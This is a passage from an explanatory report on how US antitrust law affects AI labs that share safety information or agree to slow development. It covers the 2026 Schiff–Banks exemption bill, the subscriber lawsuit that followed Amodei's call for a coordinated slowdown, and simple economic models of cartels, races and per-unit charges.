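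The best evidence for this is testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security reports that he said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter them. Employees of leading labs also privately cite their lawyers' caution.

But these accounts come from people who want the law to change, and labs have other reasons to keep information to themselves. As an earlier section showed, a lab that gives a rival a cheaper safety method loses business, and antitrust law is a more respectable reason to give for refusing than profit. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The Forum has exchanged jailbreaks and threat reports under existing law. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust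 Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The proposed remedies differ in how much protection they give.

- **Agency guidance** is quick to issue and easy to change. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state authorities.
- **A business review letter** tells firms how the Department of Justice views a specific plan. It often takes months, which is too slow for a newly discovered vulnerability.
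- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** guarantees joint research a rule-of-reason analysis and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output.
- **A new exemption** could follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets firms exchange information on cyber threats without antitrust liability.

Felstead calls federal legislation the cleanest solution and guidance a more immediate one. One of the hard cases is a coordinated pause, in which labs agree to stop developing some kinds of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output. Even OpenAI's charter might raise the issue, because it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could decide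 unilaterally to stop competing, but assisting a rival probably requires the rival's agreement.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft or copying of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human oversight. It creates two exemptions from antitrust law, one for sharing information or assistance about these risks and one for agreeing to delay or limit AI development because of them.

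| What labs do | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Exchange a jailbreak that helps attackers build weapons | Yes, if the purpose is security |
| Exchange test results on an unreleased model | Yes, if they concern a listed risk and the purpose is security |
| Exchange prices or costs | No |
| Agree to delay a model | Yes, if the purpose is to reduce a listed risk and the labs notify the Department of Justice first |

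A firm that receives information must use it for security and take reasonable steps to prevent other uses. If sued, the firms must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. The bill treats an action as exclusively for security if no more than an insubstantial part of it serves other purposes.

The ban on exchanging costs fits the theory for firms that set prices, since exchanging private costs usually hurts the firms, their buyers and society. The ban is harder to defend for firms that set quantities if the goal is total surplus, which rises when they exchange private costs, although their buyers lose. But labs have little need for cost data in a safety exchange, and the ban prevents them from using such data to agree on prices.

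The bill's exemption for delays is looser than the one Felstead proposes. Felstead wants any protection for output restrictions to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Under the bill, labs must describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Department of Justice, but the public can't see the notice, there is no time limit, and the labs need no approval. The explicit exclusions for price-fixing and dividing up markets apply only to the exemption for sharing information. If the labs prove their good faith and purpose, the government can't stop a delay by showing that it harms buyers, only by showing that the delay is likely to increase the security risks overall.

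The Just Security article considers abuse highly unlikely because of the burden of proof and the government's power to seek an injunction. Its writers had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the sponsors input on the bill and supports it. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't highlight the second exemption in its opening summary. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

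### The dispute over slowing down

The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. He wrote that the US government should mediate between the labs or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the labs could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports both statements.

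Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argue that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind accepted Amodei's proposal by publicly agreeing with it the same day, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

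The case therefore depends on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. An experiment by Freitag and colleagues gives some reason to take the claim seriously, because a single non-binding conversation about future plans was enough for players to divide up a market. But those players could settle exactly who would sell what, while broad support for slowing down doesn't specify how much a lab should slow down or when.

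Officials have been sceptical of the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions were sincere. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top antitrust official argued that competition among AI companies itself reduces risk, while a US official wanted to hear more before judging joint safety work.

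In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another preferred regulating the labs directly. Because the question was about the release of capabilities, the answers don't show that these experts oppose protecting the exchange of safety data.

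One expert objected, more fundamentally, that antitrust law may not allow courts to weigh safety against competition at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. On this reading, antitrust law leaves out harm to outsiders, as total surplus does, so preventing such harm doesn't count in favour of an agreement that restricts competition. The EU's 2023 guidelines are slightly more permissive. They count the wider social benefits of agreements with sustainability goals, but only if the product's buyers largely belong to the group that benefits and are no worse off overall.

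### Why willingness to slow down proves little

When labs share a warning, each can still decide for itself what to do about it, but under an agreement to slow down they decide together. The difference matters because labs may profit from such an agreement whether or not their models are dangerous.

In the earlier example, competing firms make 8 units and a cartel makes 6. If each unit also harms outsiders by h, the cartel spares outsiders 2h but lowers the combined surplus of firms and consumers by 10, from 64 to 54. Society gains from the cartel if h is above 5 and loses if h is below 5. The firms' joint profit rises from 32 to 36 whatever h is, so their wish to cut output is not evidence about its size. Consumer surplus falls from 32 to 18, so the subscribers who are suing could be right about their own losses even if a slowdown benefits society.

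A race has the same problem. In the earlier race for a prize of 16, two equally capable labs spend 4 each and expect to earn 4 each. If they agreed to spend 1 each, each would still have an even chance of winning but would expect to earn 7. Customers would wait longer for the new model, and outsiders would be safer only if the labs used the extra time for precautions.

A regulator can slow firms down without letting them choose the restriction. If h is 5, the best total output is 7. A charge of 1.5 on each unit would lead the two firms to produce exactly that while still competing, and the government would keep the revenue. The regulator must be able to estimate the harm, which is difficult in the case of AI. The labs know more about the hazards than a regulator does, but they have a financial reason to exaggerate them.

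If labs agree to slow down, they will need to monitor each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs at intermediate levels of risk keep to a safe pace only if they can quickly see whether a rival has sped up, and a cartel in Stigler's theory must detect cheating quickly for the same reason. An outside evaluator could report only whether each lab has passed an agreed capability threshold, and keep the labs' costs, prices and commercial plans confidential. The labs would then learn enough to maintain a pause, but little that would help them fix prices. Someone other than the labs would still have to decide whether the hazard justified the pause and when it should end.
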